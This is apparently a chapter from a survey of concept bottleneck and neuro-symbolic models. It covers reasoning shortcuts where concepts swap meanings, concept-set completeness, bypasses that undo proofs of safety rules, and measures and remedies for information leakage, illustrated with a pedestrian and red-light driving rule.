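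Separate processing was not enough to ensure that concepts had their intended meanings when the data left out some combinations. In one version of digit addition, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network could swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get every sum right. In another task, the network saw a few pairs and had to predict their sum, their product, or both.

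The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed detections and false alarms into one number, where 100 is perfect. Each cell shows the score for outputs, then the score for concepts. The entropy term rewards the network for using all the digits about equally often.

| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd pairs | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
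| With reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| With concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| With concept labels and entropy term | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| With all three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |
| Sum only | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Product only | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Sum and product | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

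Semantic Loss got almost all the sums right but almost every digit wrong. The results show that a remedy that works in one system may fail in another. An average concept score can also hide a serious error. With products alone, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks scored above 75 on concepts but never recognised one of the digits correctly.

On BDD-OIA, the network predicts which of four actions are possible: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. The researchers used DeepProbLog because it guarantees that the outputs obey the rules.

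| Training on BDD-OIA | Output F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output labels | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Output labels and entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Output and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Output and concept labels, and entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Adding concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the output score by about 3. Anyone who chose between these models by output score would pick one with much worse concepts. Without concept labels, the network produced the same combination of concepts for all the different scenes that led to certain actions.

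Shortcuts explain only part of the low concept scores, since even the networks with concept labels scored only about 60. Some of the labels were poor. For many images where the car could turn left, annotators marked the concepts needed for that decision as absent.

### What the remedies fix

The traffic rule shows how much ambiguity each remedy can remove. The figures assume that the data covers every combination and that the network fits it perfectly.

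| Remedy | Solutions left | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | Correct outputs |
| Reconstruction | 6 | A second network that redraws the scene |
| Concept labels for one of the three "stop" combinations | 9 | People to label those scenes |
| Concept labels for all three | 1 | Labels for rarer scenes too |
| Training on the emergency rule as well | 4 | Correct actions in emergencies |

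Reconstruction prevents a network from assigning the same concepts to different combinations, but it does not rule out the swap, which keeps all four combinations distinct. Marconato and colleagues consider reconstruction impractical for complex street scenes, where the network would first have to separate a pedestrian from the background.

Training on several tasks can help more than the number of remaining solutions suggests. The emergency rule leaves four solutions, but "pedestrian" is correct in all of them. The only remaining uncertainty is whether the light is red when a pedestrian is present, which affects neither rule. Finding tasks that separate the right concepts is difficult. For example, a network trained on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 that must also predict whether the first digit is larger can misread 4, 5, 3 and 2 as 3, 6, 4 and 1 and still get every answer right.

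Engineers can also add a rule. In the version with a green light, they could forbid "red light" and "green light" from being true together. If the training data contained scenes with a pedestrian at a green light, a swapped network would break this rule on them. Adding a rule requires no labels, but many tasks, such as addition, already have a complete set of rules.

An *ensemble* can reveal the shortcuts, though it doesn't remove them. The method *bears* trains several concept extractors that all give correct outputs and rewards them for learning different concepts. One might classify every pedestrian as a red light, while another does the reverse. Their average prediction is uncertain about both concepts but confident about green lights, on which all the extractors agree. Five to ten extractors were enough in practice, though each adds to the computation needed for training. Engineers can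 use the uncertainty to decide which concepts to label first.

The ensemble has to keep each extractor's combination of concepts together. Suppose there is a pedestrian and no red light, and half the extractors output only "pedestrian" while the other half output only "red light". Either output means the car should stop. If a program averaged the two concepts separately and treated them as independent, each would have probability 0.5, and the probability that neither was present would be 0.25. The car would then have a 25% probability of "go", although no extractor's output implied it. Even when the extractors agree, they can be wrong, since they can all learn the same wrong meaning.

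Renaming the concepts after training takes less effort when it works. An engineer who finds that two concepts have each other's names can exchange them. But if the network outputs "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights, renaming can't separate the two.

### How far direct labels solve the problem

Most of the concept bottleneck models, probes and separate detectors described so far learn from concept labels, so their concepts do not depend on the output alone. If training includes a scene labeled "pedestrian, no red light" and the network fits that label, it cannot have swapped the two concepts. A small labeled test set would also reveal a swap quickly.

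A network with enough capacity can fit every labeled scene and still misread a combination of concepts it has never seen. For example, if every labeled pedestrian is on a zebra crossing, the labels fit both "pedestrian" and "someone on a zebra crossing". The 21 concepts in BDD-OIA have about two million possible combinations, though many cannot occur on a road. Covering them all is unrealistic because of their number and the cost of labeling. Marconato and colleagues' survey lists concept labels among the remedies that failed to remove every shortcut on BDD-OIA.

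Labeling only a few typical examples of each concept, called *prototypes*, takes less work than full labeling. The network is then trained to classify images by their similarity to the prototypes. In theory, this can remove as many shortcuts as full labeling, but only if the images of each concept form a clear group in the network's internal representation. On BDD-OIA, it did not remove all shortcuts.

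The problem grows if the network learns the rule as well as the concepts. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues study concept bottleneck models without concept labels in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. When the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd, they count 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model learns it.

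In one example, the training data contains pairs of digits from 0 to 9 that are both even, both odd, or odd then even. A model can get every training pair right by replacing each even digit with 0 and each odd digit with 1, then subtracting the second number from the first. For an even digit followed by an odd one, this gives −1, which is not a valid answer. Concept labels can correct the digits in such a model without ensuring that it learns the intended rule, so engineers have to check the label predictor separately.

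### What a proof inherits

A formal proof cannot correct a wrong meaning, because it takes the network's concepts as given. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the swapped ambulance never goes when there is a pedestrian, and uses the ambulance's own variable in the formula:

pedestrian ⇒ not go

The proof succeeds because both the ordinary rule and the emergency exception prevent the ambulance from going when its variable "pedestrian" is true. But that variable is true when the light is red, so the engineer has proved only that the ambulance never goes at a red light. During an emergency, it will still drive at a pedestrian when there is no red light.

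A reference network trained on labeled pedestrians, like the separate specification networks that Xie and colleagues recommend, could expose the error. If the formula used this network to detect pedestrians, the same kind of search could find an image that contains a pedestrian and no red light but produces the output "go".

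## Does the concept set cover what the task and the rule need?

A network can assign the correct value to every concept it has and still lack a concept for the hazard in front of it. Suppose a driving model's concept "pedestrian" covers only people on foot, and the model has no concept for people on scooters. Every variable in the traffic rule can then be correct while the car drives at a scooter rider.

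### Complete for the task, complete for the rule

A set of concepts C is *complete for the task* when someone who knows the concepts would learn nothing more about the output Y by also seeing the input X:

I(Y; X | C) = 0

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits that X adds about Y once C is known. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) requires only that this number be close to zero. Knab and colleagues point out that the standard concept bottleneck model assumes this condition but includes no test of it.

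A set is *complete for the rule* when it can express every situation that the rule should forbid. A set can be complete for the task but not for the rule, or the reverse. Suppose engineers train a stop-or-go network on motorway recordings in which drivers brake exactly when the car ahead brakes. The single concept "car ahead braking" is complete for this task, but it can't express a rule about pedestrians. The two concepts in the traffic rule can be enough for that rule, but they aren't enough to determine where a car should steer.

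The motorway example also shows that completeness for the task depends on the data. The concept would no longer be complete if the recordings included a town. But a safety rule has to cover every situation the car will meet, including those missing from the recordings.

If two situations have the same concept values, any rule over those concepts must treat them alike. An empty road and a road with a scooter rider both give "pedestrian: false, red light: false", so a rule must either let the car go in both cases or stop it in both. Unless engineers add a concept that distinguishes the two roads, they have to accept either the missed hazard or the needless stops.

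### When the output is noisy

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, use a stricter condition. They call a set incomplete whenever H(Y | C) > 0, where H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits that remains about the output. The two conditions differ by the noise in the output:

H(Y | C) = I(Y; X | C) + H(Y | X, C)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains after you know both the concepts and the whole input. Suppose 10% of scenes show an amber light, half the drivers stop for it, and nothing in the image shows whether a given driver will stop. In all other scenes, the concepts determine the action. If "amber light" is one of the concepts, the image adds no information about the action, so I(Y; X | C) = 0. But H(Y | C) is still 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 bits, and no further concept can reduce it.

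The conditions are equivalent in Verghese and colleagues' setting, because they assume that the input determines all the relevant concepts and that these determine the output. With labels from real drivers, a set would count as incomplete under the stricter condition because of disagreements between drivers that no concept could explain.

### A completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how much of a trained model's accuracy its concepts can reproduce. They split the model at a hidden layer. A small network g receives only the concept scores and tries to reconstruct that layer's activations, and the model's own remaining layers turn the reconstruction into a prediction. The completeness score is

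η = (A_C − A_R) / (A_M − A_R)

where A_C is the best accuracy that any g can reach from the concepts, A_M is the model's normal accuracy, and A_R is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 1 means that the concepts account for all of the model's accuracy, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing.

In an example with 100 scenes, 20 contain a pedestrian, 30 contain only a red light and 50 contain neither. A model that is always right stops in 50 scenes and goes in 50, and random guessing gets half of them right. Someone who knows only whether a scene contains a pedestrian does best by stopping in 20 scenes and going in the other 80, and is right in 70 of the 100. The score is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Adding the concept "red light" raises the score to 1.

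For a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no output, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives a formula that replaces training g. If "stop" counts as 1 and "go" as −1, the average output is 1 in the 20 scenes with a pedestrian and (30 − 50) / 80 = −0.25 in the other 80. The best accuracy is then ½ + ½ × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.7, as before.

A single missing concept can reduce the score from 1 to 0. In Yeh and colleagues' example, the output depends on whether an odd number of concepts are true, and each concept is true half the time, independently of the others. If any one concept is missing, the rest predict the output no better than guessing.

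*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests labeling more concepts if the score is too low. But a high score is weak evidence about a safety rule, because it is an average over all scenes. Suppose stopping and going are equally common, one scene in 1,000 contains a scooter rider, and the concepts give the right answer in every other scene. The score is at least (0.999 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.998, even if the rule misses every scooter rider.

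### Removing concepts

Researchers often test incompleteness on CUB, the photographs of 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues used. Its 112 concepts are complete for the task by construction, because each species has its own profile of concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga varies the number of concepts used in training and finds that removing concepts lowers accuracy most in models that limit leakage, such as those with independent training. With 22 concepts, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of birds correctly.

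In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) compared several designs on CUB and on a dataset of 50 animal classes. Engineers build a *post-hoc* bottleneck from an already trained network. The table gives the percentage of images each model classified correctly.

| Model | Birds, all concepts | Birds, a quarter of them | Animals, all concepts | Animals, a tenth of them |
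|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 71.0 | 56.5 | 87.5 | 76.3 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 69.0 | 48.9 | 90.3 | 75.8 |
| Hybrid bottleneck | 73.7 | 72.1 | 88.2 | 89.4 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck with residual | 71.8 | 70.7 | 90.6 | 89.6 |
| Concept embeddings | 76.7 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| Network without concepts | 71.2 | 71.4 | 89.2 | 89.3 |

The first two models lost between 11 and 20 points. The next three, which have a bypass, lost at most a little over 2 points. The standard model still recognised the remaining bird concepts almost as well as before, with an average AUC of 88.2%, down from 89.8%. A rule about wing colour would therefore have worked almost as well as before if wing colour was among the remaining concepts.

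Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a test in *Measuring What Matters* in which they knew what was missing. Models had to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, partly by whether their feet were pointed or flat. The robots had ten kinds of feet, but only six appeared in training. One model had a single concept for whether feet were pointed or flat, and another had a separate concept for each of the six kinds seen in training.

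In the test, 40% of the robots had an unfamiliar kind of foot, so all six foot concepts were correctly "false" for them. Even after the researchers corrected every concept, the model with six foot concepts classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. For the model with one broad concept, the figures were 91% and 93%.

A traffic rule has the same problem if its variables are "person on foot" and "cyclist", because both are false for someone on a scooter. A broader variable, "person in the road", can express the hazard, but its detector still has to recognise people on scooters.

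### How bypasses recover accuracy

The three designs that kept their accuracy let other information from the image reach the output:

- A *hybrid bottleneck* adds unlabeled neurons ψ(x) beside the named concepts, so the output is f(ĉ, ψ(x)). Training decides what these neurons represent. Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 experiment used 500 of them beside 22 concepts and reached 73.3% on CUB.
- A *residual predictor* reads the image separately and adds its own score to the score from the concepts, giving f(ĉ) + r(x).
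- A *concept embedding* represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one number. The network computes one list for "present", c⁺(x), and one for "absent", c⁻(x), then mixes them according to the concept's probability p: p·c⁺(x) + (1 − p)·c⁻(x). Because both lists depend on the image, the result can carry other information even when p is exactly 1.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues from these gains that some leakage is harmless and often necessary. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts. The models identified about 78% of birds on average. They did only slightly worse with less complete sets, but correcting their concepts did more harm with those sets.

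A bypass doesn't guarantee good results in unfamiliar situations. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three bypass designs on the robots with six foot concepts. Even after they corrected every concept, none of the designs beat an ordinary network, which reached 88%. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet identified the missing foot shape from the concept embeddings with 99% accuracy, but probes trained on familiar robots were only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. Like those probes, the label predictor had learned only from familiar robots.

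Accuracy without a bypass can be low even when no concept is missing, because the label predictor may be too simple. A weighted sum, for example, can't handle cases like the arctic fox, whose fur may be white or brown. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) points out that a bypass can help here by supplying a combination such as "white and not brown". A more flexible label predictor can also help, and it doesn't require a bypass.

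Debot and Marra also measure how much a model relies on its bypass by replacing the bypass signal with one that doesn't depend on the image and counting how often the prediction stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the bypass, even in digit addition, where the concepts are sufficient. Training can penalize this reliance with little loss of accuracy. In a model that predicted attributes of celebrities, the penalty lowered accuracy from 84.94% to 84.75% and moved the largest weights for predicting "young" from unnamed neurons to concepts such as grey hair.

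Debot and Marra say that 1,000 test images are enough to estimate this measure to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, but the inequality they use gives about 4.3 points. Even a score of 99% would mean that the bypass changes one decision in a hundred.

A completeness score can't replace this measurement. Debot and Marra describe a model whose concepts contain everything the task needs, but whose label predictor gives them all a weight of zero and reads the answer from a single unnamed neuron. This model still scores 1 on one version of completeness, which compares the information in the concepts with the information in the concepts and input together. Inspecting its weights shows nothing about how the concepts affect the output.

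### What a bypass does to a built-in rule

Suppose a label predictor computes a score from "pedestrian" and "red light", each 0 or 1, and the car goes if the score is above zero. The two lines below give the score without and with a bypass signal z:

score = 2 − 5 · pedestrian − 5 · red light
score = 2 − 5 · pedestrian − 5 · red light + z

Without the bypass, a program can check all four combinations and prove that the car never goes when "pedestrian" is 1, because the score is then at most −3. With the bypass, the car goes in a scene with "pedestrian" at 1, "red light" at 0 and z at 4, because the score is 1. The proof no longer applies to the output, even though the "pedestrian" concept is correct and its weight hasn't changed.

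A shield on the final action still works, because it blocks "go" whenever "pedestrian" is true, regardless of how the network produced the action. A logic layer that first fixes the concepts and then restricts the action gives the same protection, as long as no bypass joins after that layer.

Designers can also limit the bypass so that z never exceeds 3. The score with a pedestrian then never rises above zero, and the proof holds again. CMR instead limits its bypass by letting its selector choose only from a fixed list of rules. Concept embeddings are much harder to check, because a proof would have to cover every list of numbers the network might produce for "pedestrian: present".

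None of this adds a variable that the rule is missing. A bypass may carry enough information about scooters for the car to stop for most of them, but a shield can't enforce "if scooter, stop" until someone builds an extractor for scooters. Engineers who look only at accuracy can miss this problem when the car drives well.

### Finding the missing concepts

Yeh and colleagues search for concepts by adjusting a set of directions in the model's activations to make their score as high as possible. The search also favors directions that differ from one another and that each respond to similar-looking parts of images. On artificial images with known concepts, this recovered those concepts better than the methods they compared it with. On real images, people still have to work out what each direction means. Yeh and colleagues warn that a set can score highly without making sense to people.

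Other methods start with words. Knab and colleagues describe some that add candidate concepts step by step according to how useful they are for the task. Skirzyński and colleagues tested two automatic sources of concepts on the robots. A bottleneck with concepts written by a language model got 72.7% right, and one with words ranked by CLIP got 74.2%. A standard bottleneck with the true concepts and correct labels got 84.5%. Automatic labeling may explain much of the gap, since a bottleneck with the six-foot concept set and labels from CLIP got only 71.9%.

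In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026) use unnamed signals in a bypass to recover information that the named concepts miss. Their model learns how the concepts and signals vary together, so correcting a concept also updates the related signals. They report better accuracy than competing models on several tasks with incomplete concept sets. But nobody can write a rule over the signals, because they are unnamed.

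Searching for concepts that improve accuracy is a poor way to find rare hazards. In the example with one scooter rider in 1,000 scenes, adding "scooter" would raise accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the search would probably add many other concepts first. To make a set complete for a rule, engineers need to start from a list of hazards, taken for example from accident reports, and check that each hazard changes the value of at least one variable.

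Adding a variable is easier when a language model answers a fixed list of questions and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an agent may take its next action. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that such a system is a concept bottleneck model whose concepts are the questions. A developer who learns of a new hazard can add a question without retraining the model, but still needs labeled examples to measure how often the model answers it incorrectly.

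## Does leaked information make a concept unfit for a rule?

Suppose two dashcam images each show a pedestrian, and a concept bottleneck model gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.62 for the first and 0.91 for the second. With a threshold of 0.5, the model has recognised both pedestrians. But the label predictor receives the scores themselves. In the training images, drivers usually stopped when the car ahead was braking, and the network learned to raise its "pedestrian" score when brake lights were visible. The label predictor learned to output "stop" for scores above 0.8 and "go" for lower ones, so the car stops for the second pedestrian but does not stop for the first.

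The information about brake lights is leakage. An engineer who checked only whether the concept was true or false would not notice it.

### Two kinds of leakage

Mutual information, I, makes the definition of leakage exact. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's value for it, and Y the correct output. The concept leaks information about the task if

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

and information about another concept j if

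I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

The true values belong in the comparison because real concepts are related. Pedestrians often cross at traffic lights, so even a perfect "pedestrian" concept provides some information about red lights, and only information beyond that amount counts as leakage.

### How researchers found it

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, returned to the task of grading arthritis from x-rays. They trained models with one clinical concept instead of ten and compared them with a predictor that received the concept's true value. That predictor's typical error was 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts, so their single concept value must have carried much more information than the concept itself. Models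 trained sequentially or independently had errors closer to those of the predictor given the true value.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training also leaks information, even though the concept network never sees the output labels. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and their true values allowed nothing better than guessing. A label predictor trained on the concept probabilities still got 69% right. The probabilities depend on how far each image lies from the network's boundary between "true" and "false", so they can separate images that all count as "false".

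A missing concept makes the problem worse. In another experiment, the output depended on whether at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had only two of them. With the true values of those two, the best possible AUC is 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, and each of its two concepts contained some information about the third. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed neuron to hold the missing information, but it did not reliably capture it, and the named concepts kept leaking information.

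### How they measure it now

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned the first definition into a score for each concept, the concepts-task leakage score:

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Y)/H(Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)/H(Y))

Dividing by H(Y), the total uncertainty about the output, keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Suppose that in the traffic rule, pedestrians and red lights each appear in half of all scenes, independently. The car should then stop in three scenes out of four, so H(Y) is about 0.811 bits. The true value of "pedestrian" provides 0.311 of those bits, a share of 0.384. Now suppose the model scores "pedestrian" at 0.1 on an empty road, 0.3 when there is only a red light, and 0.9 when there is a pedestrian. The first two scores both correctly count as false. But the pedestrian score alone determines the output, so its share is 1 and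 the leakage score is 1 − 0.384 = 0.616. The pedestrian score also provides half a bit about the red light, which a companion measure, the interconcept leakage score, would detect.

Parisini and colleagues observed this kind of leakage in an artificial task with the same "or" rule. At a threshold of 0.5, a leaky model and one with hard concepts had essentially the same concept accuracy. In a test with computer-generated shapes, two models got nearly all concepts and outputs right. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model kept its accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points. The second model's label predictor had learned to rely on information that the true values did not contain.

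Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure all the concepts together:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

Researchers have estimated leakage by training one classifier to predict the output from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts. The second classifier's improvement over the first is the estimated leakage. On artificial data, the estimate usually fell as the researchers reduced the leakage. However, it was sometimes negative, which mutual information cannot be. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses the same formula to compare soft concepts with hard ones, which shows how much information a threshold would remove.

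An engineer who wants to write a rule about one concept needs a leakage score for that concept. In the traffic example, the formula used by Makonnen and colleagues gives zero even though "pedestrian" is leaking heavily, because the true values of "pedestrian" and "red light" already determine the output.

A low CTL score can also be misleading. Skirzyński and colleagues calculated CTL for four designs on their fictional robots. An energy-based model, which scores how well concepts and outputs fit together, had a CTL of 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck. They explain that the energy-based model predicts the output from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts leak almost nothing because the output hardly depends on them. A badly learned concept can also hide leakage, since the information it has lost may cancel out the information it has gained.

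### Why ordinary training allows it

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the training objective itself is to blame for leakage. The usual explanation is that something went wrong in training, such as too little weight on the concept loss. The concept loss requires each value to contain everything needed to predict its concept, and the task loss requires the values together to predict the output. Neither loss penalises extra information in a value. In the worst case, one concept's representation could encode the entire image and still satisfy the concept loss perfectly.

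The concept loss trains the representation to be *sufficient*, or to contain the information needed to predict the concepts, but a real bottleneck must also be *minimal* and contain nothing else. The usual objective also encourages leakage when the concepts omit information relevant to the task, because extra information then lowers the task loss.

Experiments by Parisini and colleagues support this argument. Raising the weight of the concept loss reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and very high weights could make the model fail at its task. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a weighted sum as the label predictor increased it in 7 of 9 comparisons where the task needed something more flexible. Raw scores leaked more than probabilities. In models with concept embeddings, stronger supervision removed leakage from the probabilities, but the lists of numbers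 contained more information about other concepts, so checking only the probabilities would give false reassurance.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to give the label predictor hard concepts instead of soft ones. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts provided no information about the output. Soft concepts still gave high accuracy, while hard concepts reduced it to about 50%, as expected when the concepts are uninformative. A second remedy is independent training, which trains the label predictor on true concept values, so it never learns to use the information leaked through the decimals of soft concepts.

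*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) compares these remedies directly on images of birds and animals. The table gives the percentage of images each model classified correctly.

| Concepts and training | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 70.8 | 87.6 |
| Hard, joint | 65.0 | 85.3 |
| Soft, independent | 63.9 | 85.2 |
| Hard, independent | 64.4 | 83.6 |

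All four versions predicted the concepts equally well, getting about 95.6% of the values right for birds and 97.9% for animals. The remedies therefore lost 6 or 7 points on birds and 2 to 4 on animals without making the concepts less accurate. Designers can recover some of the loss by adding concepts. *AnyBottle* (2026), which describes a method for choosing concepts, recommends binary concepts for symbolic use but finds that on every dataset it tests, fewer concepts are enough if they are continuous.

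Hard concepts can still leak information. A hard variable that is always correct is identical to the true value, so it can carry extra information only through its errors. With a low error rate, the two variables in the traffic rule can therefore leak little. But a model that has 112 bird concepts and gets 95.6% of the values right averages about five errors per image, and joint training can arrange those errors to help predict the species.

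A third remedy adds the missing penalty to the training objective. Almudévar and colleagues minimise I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that Zⱼ, the model's internal value for concept j, contains about the image X beyond the concept Cⱼ itself. In practice, they set a target for Zⱼ of 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and penalise the squared distance from the target. The two pedestrians at the start of this section would then have the same target, with or without brake lights.

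To test the penalty, they left some properties of the images out of the concept set. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about those properties the model's internal values removed, beyond what the concepts revealed. The table shows the percentages for a standard bottleneck and for the strongest penalty.

| Dataset | Leakage, standard | Leakage, with penalty | Task accuracy, standard | Task accuracy, with penalty |
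|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| Animals | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

The first two datasets show objects under controlled conditions, and the task was to identify an object's shape from concepts that predict it poorly. The standard model's near-perfect accuracy came mostly from leakage, and fell sharply once the penalty removed the leakage. On the three sets of photographs, accuracy fell by only 2 to 4 points, but much of the leakage remained. On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed almost none of it. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is hard to remove completely from datasets whose images vary widely.

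Galliamov and colleagues, who also penalise information about the image, report a better trade-off between accuracy and leakage. For jointly trained models with soft concepts, accuracy on birds rose from 70.8% to 72.7%, though results on animals were mixed. They also report less leakage, but they measured it with older scores, the Oracle and Niche Impurity Scores. Parisini and colleagues had found that both scores are clearly positive even for independently trained models with hard concepts, which they treat as free of leakage by construction. In Galliamov and colleagues' experiments, the Oracle score for that kind of model was 3.77, not far below the 4.69 for the jointly trained model with soft concepts.

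This penalty also may not target the right thing, because the objective rewards concepts for containing information about the output, and leakage about the task is an excess of that same information. Higher accuracy with the same concepts could mean that the model learned them better, or that they now leak more of what the task needs. A comparison using CTL would help to distinguish these explanations.

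### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because concepts are usually incomplete and an accurate model then needs the information about the label that they leave out, I(Y; X | C). The important question is where the model stores that information.

The proposal is to allow *benign leakage*. Suppose each concept's representation consists of C̄ᵢ, the part that changes when someone overwrites the concept, and Rᵢ, the remainder. Let R be all the remainders together. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions.

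*Sufficiency* requires the remainders to contain what the concepts lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

*Localisation* requires the information about a concept that matters for the output to be in that concept's own part:

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Here C₋ᵢ means all the true concepts except the ith, and Ĉ₋ᵢ means their representations. In the driving example, a model could represent "pedestrian" by two numbers, one for whether a pedestrian is present and one for the brake lights. The model could then use both facts, and an engineer could change the first number without changing the second. The single score of 0.62 or 0.91 mixes the two facts, so overwriting it with 1 erases the information about the brake lights.

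Engineers can encourage sufficiency with an extra training loss, which measures the model's error on the task when every concept has its true value. If overwriting a concept leaves the remainders alone and the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest possible value of this loss is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training cannot change H(Y | C), so the only way to lower the loss further is to put more useful information into the remainders.

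No similar method exists for localisation, which is hard to optimise directly. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that it often emerges anyway, because using the concept value that training supplies is simpler than learning to encode the same information again elsewhere. In one experiment, a network trained with the extra loss but without any concept loss still learned to align chosen neurons with concepts, with an average AUC of about 81%. Even when leakage is benign, the label predictor may use the remainders instead of the concepts.

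### A leaky and a non-leaky model compared

The main evidence comes from the previous section's two models with 22 bird concepts. The hybrid bottleneck, trained with the extra loss, leaks information, and the independently trained model does not.

| Measure | Leaky model | Non-leaky model |
|---|---|---|
| Birds identified correctly | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Average concept ROC-AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |

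The leaky model was far more accurate than the non-leaky one, and the two recognised the concepts almost equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs that each model weighted most heavily for each species. The leaky and non-leaky models had an average of 4.31 of these inputs in common. Two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting point had 4.45 in common, and the difference between these averages is not statistically significant. A hybrid model trained without the extra loss had only 2.01 in common with the non-leaky model. By this measure, the well-trained leaky model used the concepts much as the non-leaky one did.

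This is good evidence that leakage need not spoil or displace the concepts. It is weaker evidence about what determines the output, because many small weights can together contribute more than a few large ones. If each input is at most 1, five weights of 1 can add 5 to a species' score, while 500 weights of 0.05 can add 25. The accuracy figures show that other information matters, since the leaky model must have been right on at least a quarter of the images that the non-leaky model got wrong.

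Espinosa Zarlenga replies to critics that the leaky model is not worse under any agreed definition of interpretability, and that a partial explanation is still useful. Two safety objections remain: a label predictor may learn shortcuts from accidental patterns in the leaked information, and leakage may make corrections unreliable when the data changes. Espinosa Zarlenga calls both concerns legitimate but does not try to refute them, arguing that shortcuts affect neural networks in general. That limit is reasonable for a paper about concept-based models, but it leaves out the main worry for a safety rule, since engineers would choose a bottleneck partly to avoid the shortcuts of ordinary networks.

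### Which rules leakage damages

A shield that blocks "go" whenever "pedestrian" scores above 0.5 stops the car for a pedestrian scored 0.62 just as it does for one scored 0.91, whatever the label predictor would have done. Leakage in the score does no harm here because no trained component after the threshold can use it. The same is true of GAVEL's rules, which combine ones and zeros.

The threshold has to be right, however. If engineers raised it to 0.7 to reduce false alarms, the shield would miss the first pedestrian and tend to miss others whenever the car ahead was not braking. Leakage would then appear as ordinary detection errors, but concentrated in those situations. An average error rate could hide this, so engineers should measure missed pedestrians separately with and without brake lights ahead.

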